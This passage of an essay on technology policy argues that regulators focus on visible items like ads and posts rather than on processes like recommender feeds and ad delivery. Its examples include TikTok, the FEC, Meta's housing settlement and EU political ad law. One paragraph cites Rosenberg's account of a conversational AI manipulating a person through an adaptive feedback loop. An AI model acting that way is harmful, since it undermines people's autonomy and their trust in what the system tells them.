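# Why technology policy attends to visible outputs more than to the processes behind them

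## Artifacts, processes and the claim to be tested

Technology policy covers the laws, budgets and enforcement that governments use to deal with the effects of new technologies. Much of it concerns things that an official can open and examine, such as an advertisement, a social media post, a video or the file that holds a trained AI model. But some of the harm that people attribute to technology comes from the way a system selects, orders or adapts what each person receives. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) describes a habit among regulators and scholars of judging platforms post by post, as if moderation were a series of court rulings, and overlooking the decisions that platforms make before any post comes up for review. The wider question is whether the same habit appears across technologies and, if so, what causes it.

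An official can judge an advertisement for a diet product by comparing its promises with the medical evidence, without knowing who saw it. The advertisement is an artifact, a bounded item that someone can inspect by itself. The system that decides who sees it next is a process, a sequence of actions and responses over time whose effect nobody can determine from any one item it produces. That system might show the advertisement once to an adult who scrolls past and forty times to a teenager who lingers, with identical wording each time. (Lawyers who work on genetically modified crops use "process" differently, to mean the method of production.) Policy attention means the hearings, bills, rules, budgets and enforcement that governments give to a problem, and they can direct it at the advertisement, the system or both.

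### A feed of lawful clips

A hypothetical video feed makes the gap between artifacts and processes easy to measure. The feed serves clips in batches of 100. Every clip in the catalogue is lawful, and one clip in the first batch is about sadness. A user watches that clip to the end and skips the others. The software treats this as a sign of interest and doubles the share of sad clips in the next batch, and the user keeps watching them.

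| Rounds of watching | Sad clips per 100 | Unlawful clips per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 |

After *n* rounds the share is 2ⁿ percent. The doubling has to stop before the seventh round, which would require 128 sad clips in a batch of 100. A reviewer who examined all 600 clips one at a time, without a mistake, would find 63 about sadness and none that breaks a rule, but would miss the growth because it lies in the order in which the clips arrive. The growth is also hard to see in averages. If one user in a hundred reaches 32 percent while the rest stay at 1 percent, the share across the whole platform rises only to 1.31 percent.

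Tests on TikTok suggest that doubling is a fair guess for a single step. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers copied portions of one account's watch history onto new accounts, registered as 13-year-olds in France, and recorded what the app recommended next. When 4.9 percent of the watched videos were sad or depressive, almost 13 percent of the recommendations were too. When 7.6 percent were, so were 16 percent of the recommendations. The researchers found a weaker response to videos about self-harm. This automated part of the study used only 12 accounts and measured one step, so it cannot confirm that the growth compounds.

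In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a preliminary finding against the same feed. It said that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and that this repetition can do harm when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, 2026). Officials had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, and said such clips could look harmless on their own but become damaging through repetition (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026) and can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

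### Between artifact and process

The distinction between artifacts and processes is one of degree. Infinite scroll, in which a feed never reaches a bottom, is a design feature, a nameable part of a product that a rule or a court can address. An official can confirm its presence on a phone in a few seconds, but its effect appears only over an evening of use. The Commission objected to it in February 2026, arguing that a constant supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Officials later told reporters that the November case differed from scrolling and notifications because it concerned the recommender system, the software that selects and orders what each user sees.

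A conversation resembles a single advertisement even less than a feed does. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, described persuasion by a conversational AI as a loop in which the system tries to influence a person, senses the reaction, adjusts its approach and repeats. A patient inspector could work through the catalogue that a feed draws on, but a conversation has no catalogue to inspect because each reply depends on what the person has just said.

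Processes also leave artifacts. A watch history is a file, and Amnesty's researchers could copy one onto new accounts because TikTok lets users download theirs. A regulator who requires a company to keep such records opens part of the process to inspection. The practical test is therefore how much of the effect an inspector would miss by examining items one at a time. The inspector would miss almost none of the effect of a false promise in an advertisement, but almost all of the effect of the doubling feed.

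### Five stages at which the artifact can win attention

To regulate a technology, officials have to notice a problem, prove harm, define what the law will cover, write a rule and enforce it. They can focus on the artifact at any of these stages, even if they were considering the process at the previous stage.

An item that a journalist can print or a legislator can play at a hearing is easier to notice than the doubling feed, which exists only in one person's viewing record. The Washington Post analysed the histories of nearly 900 US TikTok users who agreed to share them, and found that mental health videos were harder to clear from a feed than many other kinds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Parents face the same obstacle with fewer resources. One French mother told Amnesty International that she spent six months reporting videos from her daughter's feed and was told 90 percent of the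 time that the video broke no rule. Amnesty partly blames poor moderation, since some of the videos its researchers saw plainly broke the rules. But even a perfect moderator would have had to judge each video by itself, because the mother could only report single videos.

To prove that a sequence of posts caused harm, an investigator needs a record of that sequence. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing thousands of posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. In August 2022, less than a month before the inquest began, Instagram's owner, Meta, handed over more than 1,200 of the posts she had engaged with, according to *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement by the family's law firm, Leigh Day. Meta's witness, assessing posts individually, conceded that two of those shown to the inquest would have violated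 Instagram's policies but said that the vast majority were safe. The coroner also considered their combined effect. He found that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of such material, some of it unrequested, and that what Molly viewed had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He also found some of the posts particularly graphic, so the case involves harmful items as well as a harmful sequence.

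Drafters then have to name what a statute regulates. The words "advertisement" and "post" are well established, but drafters have no equally established word for a pattern of recommendations. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorted the legal problems that follow technical change into four types: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose justification has disappeared. In the case of the doubling feed, a ban on unlawful clips covers too little, because it does not apply to the feed however strictly a court reads it.

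Drafters have more choices than a ban. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three stages at which a regulator can intervene: when a firm plans, when it acts, and at the point of output, meaning the effects on society. For the invented feed, a planning rule would oblige the company to test for runaway repetition and keep the results. A rule on action might forbid the software to use watching time as a signal, and an output rule might cap the share of one theme in any user's feed. All three address the process, including the cap, which nobody could check by looking at a single clip. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules, or "management-based regulation", suit industries where firms differ from one another and regulators find outputs hard to monitor. Such rules also require more work from a regulator, who has to decide what counts as good management.

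Enforcement can undo the work of the earlier stages. EU law already requires TikTok to assess the risks of its recommender system, and the company says it uses "dispersion" models to avoid serving a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. Yet Isola (2026) pointed out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's evidence for its own rating of the remaining risk includes counts of videos it removed for breaking its policies. Dispersion applies to videos that stay up, so the removal counts don't show whether TikTok still serves users a series of similar videos.

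### The claim and what would count against it

The testable claim is that where a technology does harm both through single items and through a process, governments adopt binding rules on the items first and on the process later. A further part of the claim is that the delay is longer where outsiders find the process harder to see.

Testing the claim means dating the first binding rule on a technology's outputs and the first on the process behind them, then measuring the gap. The tester has to judge how visible a process is without looking at how regulators responded, because otherwise the third part of the claim becomes true by definition. One workable criterion is whether an outsider can reconstruct the process without the company's help. The comparison should include technologies that have no process rule yet, with their gaps counted as ongoing, because leaving them out would make the delays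 look shorter than they are.

American meat inspection fits the order. Under a 1907 law, federal inspectors judged carcasses by sight and smell, and in 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require firms to analyse and control the hazards at each stage of processing. Coglianese and Lazer, who recount both steps, also give reasons to be cautious about the 89-year gap. The early inspectors checked sanitary conditions in the plant as well as the meat, and the later rules responded to growing concern about microbes, which inspectors cannot see or smell. Chemical safety fits less well, because a visible disaster led to a process rule within eight years. In 1984, an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and by 1992 American regulators required firms that handled large quantities of dangerous chemicals to work out what could go wrong and manage the risk.

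Several findings would weaken the claim. One is a series of technologies for which the process rule came before the artifact rule. Genetically modified crops may be an example, although "process" has a different meaning there. Another is a similar delay between the two rules whether the process was visible or hidden. The claim would also be weaker if the artifacts did most of the harm, because governments would then have been right to regulate them first. Only cases in which someone had already pointed to the process when the artifact rule passed can distinguish a bias from a sensible priority.

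The choice of cases matters as much as the dates, since anyone illustrating the claim will remember the episodes that fit it. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, took three well-regarded studies in comparative politics whose cases all shared the outcome being explained, tested their arguments on cases selected without regard to outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, observed that disputes over such bias often come down to how a researcher defines the outcome and which comparison is right. A partisan of either side could rescue a failing argument by deciding after the fact whether a ban on infinite scroll, for example, is an artifact rule or a process rule.

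Klonick (2023) raised an objection of this kind to Douek's article in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. Klonick argued that Douek had built her "standard picture" of the scholarship from eight works, with no stated method for choosing them, and that those works discuss systems at length. Klonick accepted that lawmakers are preoccupied with famous single cases but blamed the media and lawmakers themselves. She added that individual decisions remain parts of any system worth studying. The two scholars disagree more about the cause of this preoccupation than about whether it exists, and neither measured how common it is.

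### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, published an older explanation for late regulation in 1980. He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, the technology is entrenched. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that by then "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge advised keeping several options open and deciding in small steps. He also favoured technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Many small power stations, for example, are easier to correct than a few huge ones. Later critics found his division between early and late too simple, arguing that technology and society shape each other throughout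 development.

Collingridge's dilemma is about timing, whereas the artifact claim is about what officials examine. Waiting would not solve the problem of the doubling feed, because officials who reviewed it clip by clip for ten years would keep finding clips lawful and see no sign of the growth. An official who obtained viewing histories could detect it in the first week. Collingridge's dilemma on its own also doesn't explain why rules about clips would come before rules about feeds, since it predicts that both will come late.

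Poor visibility and entrenchment can compound each other. While regulators spend years on clips, advertisers and video makers adapt to the feed's ranking, which makes the ranking more expensive to change. A long wait for a process rule may therefore reflect entrenchment as much as poor visibility, so a fair test has to compare technologies that were about equally entrenched when regulators took them up.

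## From broadcast advertisements to targeted ones

Advertising offers an early test of the claim, because advertisements have changed less than the process that distributes them. In 2002 everyone watching a television station at the same moment saw the same political advertisement. A rival campaign could record it and answer it the next day, a journalist could check its figures, and a regulator could replay it. Advertisers picked programmes with an audience in mind, and campaigns had long posted different letters to different households, but outsiders could follow many of these choices. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, point out that people could see advertisements aimed at another group by watching the programmes or reading the newspapers meant for that group.

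### The 50,000-person test

The US Congress wrote election law around this kind of advertisement. In 2002 it created a category called the "electioneering communication" to cover advertisements that praised or attacked a candidate shortly before an election without telling anyone how to vote. The Federal Election Commission, which administers the law, explains in *Electioneering Communications* that an advertisement belongs to the category if it refers to a clearly identified federal candidate and is distributed for a fee by broadcast, cable or satellite within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary. An official could check most of these criteria from a recording of the advertisement and the date it aired. Large spenders had to report such advertisements, and corporations and unions, with limited exceptions, could not pay for them until the Supreme Court struck down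 that ban in 2010.

In congressional races the advertisement also had to be "targeted to the relevant electorate", which, according to the FEC, means that at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state can receive it. "Targeted" described the reach of a signal, regardless of who was watching. The FEC (2002) expected the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, to build a database of potential audiences, though both agencies recognised that this would be difficult. The test remains in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, which gives the advertiser a complete defence if the database showed fewer than 50,000 potential recipients when the advertisement went out.

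### Carrying the rules over to the internet

The 2002 definition left out the internet. In 2006 the FEC covered part of it under another rule, by treating paid advertisements on other people's websites as "public communications". Political committees have to include a disclaimer saying who paid for such communications. The FEC's *Public communications* also lists older forms, including newspapers, billboards and mass mailings of more than 500 pieces. The pieces in a mass mailing have to be identical or substantially similar, so letters that differed substantially from household to household would not count as one.

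Technology companies then asked the FEC to excuse small advertisements from the disclaimer requirement. Google's advertisements had about 95 characters, and the company planned to put the disclaimer on the page that opened after a click. The FEC found that this would not break the law, although the commissioners disagreed on why. Facebook's advertisements had up to 160 characters. Campaign Legal Center and Democracy 21's *Comments on Draft Advisory Opinions 2011-9 A and B (Facebook)* (2011) describe the company's request to use two exceptions, one for "small items" such as campaign buttons and one for cases where a disclaimer is "impracticable".

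One FEC draft opinion rejected both exceptions but accepted a link to a disclaimer. The Republican National Committee's *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2011-09 (Facebook)* (2011) supported a second draft, which found a disclaimer impracticable. Neither draft won the four votes that an opinion needs, so Facebook got no ruling (FEC, *AOR 2011-09 (Facebook)*, 2011). The commissioners later decided that certain Facebook advertisements needed a disclaimer, and noted that these were much larger than the ones in the 2011 request (*FEC Concludes Certain Facebook Ads Require Disclaimers*, 2018). A general rule from December 2022 allows a shortened disclaimer, with a link or similar device leading to the rest, when the full text would fill more than a quarter of the advertisement.

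For more than a decade, the commissioners argued about what a voter should be able to read on an advertisement. But even an advertisement with a perfect disclaimer can be shown to 900 selected people without their neighbours ever learning that it exists. In 2017 a group of senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended the 2002 definition to the internet and required large platforms to publish a description of the audience each political advertiser had targeted. Congress did not pass it. Companies have set some limits themselves. *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, planned to restrict campaign advertisements in the week before the 2026 midterm elections. Like the 2002 law, that policy depends on what an advertisement is about and when it runs.

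### A targeted campaign, step by step

A hypothetical example shows how an online advertisement reaches its audience. A group that wants voters to approve a limit on rents buys advertisements on Facebook.

The platform already has a profile of each user, built from what the person has entered, read and clicked. Ali and colleagues reported that by 2019 Facebook offered advertisers more than 1,000 well-defined targeting attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones.

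The group then chooses who may see the advertisement, a step called targeting. It can select people by age, place or interest, upload a list of names, or ask for users who resemble its existing supporters. Some categories have been personal. Facebook once let advertisers limit an audience to people it classified as "Christian" or "Childfree", according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Stemming from HUD Discrimination Complaint*. For the rent campaign, the group selects a broad audience of every adult renter in the state.

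Each time one of those renters opens the app, the platform runs an auction among the advertisements competing for the space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose the bid is $2 per click and the quality score is 0.01. The software predicts a 3 percent chance of a click from a 25-year-old renter and a 1 percent chance from a 70-year-old. The total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 for the 25-year-old and 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 for the 70-year-old. If the best competing advertisement has a total value of 0.05 in both auctions, only the 25-year-old sees the campaign's message, although the group asked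 to reach both.

That automated choice among eligible people, called delivery optimisation, also shapes the response data that the platform collects next. Clicks from young renters support the prediction about them, while older renters get few chances to disprove theirs. The advertiser cannot see the calculation. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's software controls every value in the formula, usually including the bid, which it sets within the advertiser's budget.

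The group then revises the campaign. It drops a picture that drew few clicks and tries others, and each new picture can attract a different audience. Software now also does some of this work. Under Meta's terms of 30 October 2026, advertisers alone are responsible for the changes that Meta's AI makes to their advertisements (Rijo, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, 2026). Meta paused an update to its terms due on 20 November, but the advertising terms still in force let it crawl advertisers' websites (Southern, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, 2026). Advertisers have also lost some control over placement. In August, Meta said that an automated system would choose where advertisements appear and that advertisers could no longer decide which apps showed them (Hutchinson, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, 2026).

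### Two scandals and the archives that followed

In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, had bought about 3,000 advertisements for roughly $100,000. Facebook estimated that 10 million people in the United States had seen at least one of them. Most of the advertisements named no candidate and dealt with divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns. The 2002 definition would not have covered these even if Congress had extended it to the internet, because it requires a clearly identified candidate. The agency's unpaid posts reached far more people, through the feed.

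Six months later, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz that about 270,000 people had installed, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million users. Cambridge Analytica had advertised its ability to tailor messages to personality, so the scandal was about a process from the start. The hearings it prompted in Washington, London and Brussels are evidence that politicians notice processes as well as artifacts.

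The penalties, however, concerned data. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its handling of users' privacy, and the settlement set no limit on political targeting. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica's methods were mostly well-known processes using common technology.

The most visible change for the public was an archive of the advertisements themselves. Facebook opened a searchable library of US political advertisements in May 2018, and Google opened one soon afterwards. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta describes its tools as more transparent than those of any other platform and notes that political advertisers must prove their identity. The table follows the steps of the rent campaign through Meta's US library.

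| Step | What the library shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Nothing | What the platform has inferred about each user |
| Audience choice | Since 2022, a summary of the advertiser's choices across its advertisements | The choices behind a single advertisement |
| Auction | Ranges for money spent and times shown | Bids, predictions and competing advertisements |
| Delivery | Age, gender and region of the people reached | Their race, and the eligible people passed over |
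| Response data | Nothing | Clicks, and what the software learned from them |
| Revision | The versions that ran | The results that led to each change |

Ad libraries do help outsiders study spending and reach. Imana and colleagues sampled 32,867 US political advertisements from 2024 in Meta's library. Together, the advertisements had 1.3 billion impressions, or appearances on a screen, and the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of those impressions.

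But an archive of political advertisements depends on the platform recognising which ones are political. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) found in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* that Facebook missed 61 percent more political advertisements worldwide than it detected. Ali and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that Facebook's notices telling users why they saw an advertisement were incomplete and sometimes misleading.

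### Skewed delivery after neutral targeting

Outsiders had to buy advertisements themselves to see what happens between an advertiser choosing an audience and an ad appearing on someone's screen. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, keeping the target audience the same and changing one element at a time, such as the budget or the picture.

Budget alone changed who saw an advertisement. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people reached at the lowest daily spending limits and less than 45 percent at the highest. A likely explanation is that other advertisers compete harder for women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to show them ads.

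Content had a larger effect. An advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75 percent male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience more than 90 percent female, although neither specified a sex. Most of the difference came from the picture. The researchers then made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. Among all US users, the invisible "masculine" pictures went to an audience roughly 60 percent male, and the invisible "feminine" ones to an audience roughly 45 percent male. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software had probably classified the images and steered the advertisements accordingly.

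The researchers next advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. All the advertisements ran for the same 24 hours, targeted the same audience and used the same bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90 percent male and more than 70 percent white. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and those for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75 percent Black. The audiences for housing advertisements also differed by race. White users made up an estimated 27 percent of the audience for luxury rentals and 49 percent for cheap houses for sale.

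Ali and colleagues had to infer the race of the people reached because Facebook did not report it. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose public records state their race, and arranged the lists so that white voters came from one set of regions and Black voters from another. The region in Facebook's report therefore indicated a viewer's probable race. For housing, they ran each advertisement twice, with the regions reversed, to rule out local differences in demand. About 10 percent of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, and the results describe only the researchers' own advertisements. The researchers distinguish skewed delivery from unlawful discrimination, which is a matter for courts.

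An inspector would have found nothing wrong with those job advertisements or with the advertiser's targeting. In March 2019 Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues argue that such limits cannot remove skew that arises in delivery, when the platform selects who sees an ad. The limits may even give delivery a larger role, because a broader audience leaves the platform more people to choose from.

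### The housing settlement with Meta

American housing law first regulated what advertisements said, with the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbidding them to state a racial preference. Regulations from 1989 also prohibit advertisers from selecting media or locations in ways that keep housing information from protected groups. This early rule about audiences was workable partly because anyone could find out which neighbourhood a newspaper served.

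The Department of Housing and Urban Development took action against Facebook in March 2019, and its complaint suggested that the platform itself might cause discrimination. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" about the role of the platform's delivery systems. Ali and colleagues published their results within a week.

The case ended in June 2022 with a settlement approved by a federal court. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The company stopped using a tool that found audiences for housing ads by their resemblance to other users, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers options directly related to protected traits. It also had to change how it delivered housing ads. The Justice Department described the lawsuit as its first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under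 the Act.

The new software, the Variance Reduction System, compares two groups. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen advertisements on Meta's platforms. The actual audience consists of those who see this particular advertisement. For each demographic group *g*, the system calculates a share of impressions in both:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share of *g* − delivered share of *g*|

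If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but men receive 40 percent of the advertisement's impressions and women 60 percent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent. The system then raises or lowers bids to reduce this gap. It predicts which adjustment will work from a summary of the user, without receiving any individual's race or sex.

By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race. The Justice Department announced these targets in January 2023, along with an outside reviewer and court oversight through 27 June 2026. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a rule on outputs, like a cap on one theme in a feed, and it governs a process.

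Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of advertisements, with one of each pair labelled as housing to switch the system on. The variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 relevant tests without the system and below 10 percent in all 18 with it. But the researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average of the adjusted advertisements, which assumes that the system works as intended. On average, the adjusted advertisements reached 9.82 percent fewer people and cost 12.02 percent more per thousand people reached. In four of six closely studied pairs, both groups being compared saw the adjusted advertisement less.

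The settlement's wording is looser than its percentages suggest. It counts impressions instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. It also gives large and small advertisements equal weight. If housing campaigns vary in size as much as the political ones in Meta's library, the company could leave out the largest 19 percent and still meet the target for race, while nearly four fifths of impressions went unadjusted. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did so. The outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, works from totals that the company supplies and runs no test advertisements.

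Meta volunteered to apply the system to job and credit advertisements, but Imana and colleagues found much weaker results there. The audience for a hair-product advertisement was 43 to 44 percent Black when it was labelled as housing, and 55 to 60 percent Black when it was labelled as credit or employment. With no adjustment, the audience was 60 to 65 percent Black. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users what they want to see in advertisements for economic opportunities, instead of relying on the platform's judgement of relevance.

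Housing law dealt first with the message, then with the advertiser's choice of audience, and last with the platform's delivery. That order fits the claim that policy attends more to visible outputs than to the processes behind them. The 54 years between the first rule and the last are weak evidence of neglect, because automated delivery did not exist for most of that time. It is fairer to count from the department's complaint of March 2019, just over three years before there was a binding rule.

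### Europe regulates targeting itself

The European Union regulates both political advertisements and how their audiences are chosen in a single law, Regulation 2024/900. Each advertisement must carry a label and a notice of who paid for it and how much. The law also limits the use of personal data to choose an online audience. The advertiser or platform must have collected the data from the person directly, with explicit consent for its use in political advertising, and may not profile people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, religion or political opinion. These limits apply to a platform's delivery optimisation as well as to the advertiser's targeting.

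The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The EU's main rules for political advertisements and its rules for targeting them therefore arrived together, which the claim does not predict. Several member states had restricted political advertising on television decades earlier, so a test that started from national law would find a long delay before the targeting rules.

Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU four days before that date, citing "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties". Google left the market too, although the law did not require either company to leave. *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (Dachwitz, 2026) blames the companies, arguing that they banned political advertising out of calculation when they could have followed the rules. Who Targets Me (2026), a group that tracks digital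 campaigning, instead blames lawmakers. It argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* that they added rules on targeting to what should have been a law about transparency and the identity of advertisers, and it thinks the platforms would probably have stayed under a narrower law.

The withdrawal is incomplete. Politicians' advertisements were still appearing on Meta in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026), and the company rejects them when it learns of them. In Germany, Who Targets Me counted a few hundred advertisements mentioning the main parties in the months before the Saxony-Anhalt state election, although few came from official campaigns and they reached few people.

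EU officials are building an archive of political advertisements, though the two largest sellers have left the market. A pilot repository opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026, and its notices will record sponsors, spending and the origin of the money (The Brussels Times, *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect*, 2026). On 4 November the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, met interested parties to review early experience with the law and discuss how to make it clearer and easier to follow, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

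Commercial advertising also remains hard to inspect. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, had not yet shown whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising systems worked.

### How much targeting adds

Microtargeting, or matching messages to narrow groups of voters, helps a campaign only if people respond differently to the same messages. Suppose one advertisement moves young voters by 3 points and older voters by 1, and a second does the reverse. If the groups are equal in size, showing either advertisement to everyone gains 2 points on average, while showing each group the advertisement that works better on it gains 3. If the effects are instead 2.1 and 1.9, matching raises the average only from 2 to 2.1.

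Political advertising appears to be closer to the second case. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context…* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) pooled 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little between kinds of people. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) found more room for gains on policy issues. In one study, targeted messages did at least 70 percent better than the alternatives, but mainly on one of two issues. Matching messages to more than one personal characteristic added no detectable benefit.

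Survey experiments of this kind make people watch an advertisement that they might otherwise scroll past. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) warn in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that results from such controlled exposure do not necessarily hold in a real campaign. Allcott and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a large field experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, by removing political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. They detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. An effect too small to detect could still matter in a very close race, and the study could not measure what would happen if everyone stopped receiving campaign advertisements.

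These results weaken one of the complaints about the European law. Who Targets Me argues that the companies' withdrawal helped the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of political advertising spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. But if online advertisements barely change how people vote, losing them can't have hurt the mainstream parties very much.

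These studies also weaken the charge that American regulators neglected a powerful tool of persuasion while they argued over disclaimers. Leaving campaign targeting alone may have done little damage to elections, although the commissioners who debated 160-character advertisements in 2011 could not have known that, since the studies all came later. In jobs and housing, however, the harm from targeting does not depend on persuasion, because a woman who never sees an advertisement for a lumber job loses the chance to apply.

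## From individual posts to algorithmic feeds

Most of what people see on social media is unpaid, but software selects and orders these posts as well as the ads, using predictions much like those in Meta's advertising auction. For roughly two decades, legislatures and courts made rules about the posts and left the ordering to the platforms. They have since begun to regulate feeds, mostly through individual features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

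### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens an app, the software first gathers candidates, which include posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that similar users have liked. Twitter, which published part of its code in 2023, explained that it cut hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 for each user before ranking them. The software then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways, and combines the predictions into a score:

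score = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted chance of that reaction)

The company chooses how much weight each prediction gets. In Twitter's published code, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. A TikTok document that The New York Times described in 2021 contained a similar formula that combined predicted likes, comments and playing time.

Suppose a platform weights a finished video at 4, a like at 1 and a comment at 10. A teenager opens the app, and the software has three videos it could show her.

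| Video | Chance she finishes it | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's birthday | 30% | 20% | 2% | 1.60 |
| A recipe | 40% | 5% | 1% | 1.75 |
| A stranger's diet diary | 50% | 2% | 3% | 2.32 |

The diet diary comes first, although she is less likely to "like" it than either of the others. She watches it to the end, so the software raises its estimate of the chance that she will finish similar videos from 50 to 60 percent, and the next diet diary scores 2.72. If the company stopped counting finished videos, the original scores would fall to 0.40 for the birthday, 0.15 for the recipe and 0.32 for the diary, and the birthday would come first even though the videos were the same. To explain the order, an official would need the weights and the predictions from that moment, which a copy of the diet diary doesn't contain.

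### The post as the unit of law

American law focused on individual posts before ranked feeds existed. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service with bulletin boards, could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because the company screened its boards. Another court had earlier cleared a rival, CompuServe, which did no screening. Screening therefore increased a company's legal risk.

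Congress removed that risk in 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. The law has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property.

Congress chose a different arrangement for copyright in 1998, called notice and takedown. The copyright owner tells the host which item infringes and where to find it, and the host has to remove it promptly to keep its protection from damages. The EU applied a similar principle to all illegal content in 2000, so a host lost its protection if it knew about an illegal item and left it up. In 2017 Germany went further and gave large social networks 24 hours to remove a plainly unlawful post after a complaint.

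These laws differ in how much they require of a host, but each depends on facts about a particular item, such as who wrote it and whether it is illegal. That approach suited bulletin boards, where messages usually appeared in the order people sent them, but it doesn't suit the teenager's feed, because nobody can send a takedown notice about where a lawful video appears in it.

### Ranking in the American courts

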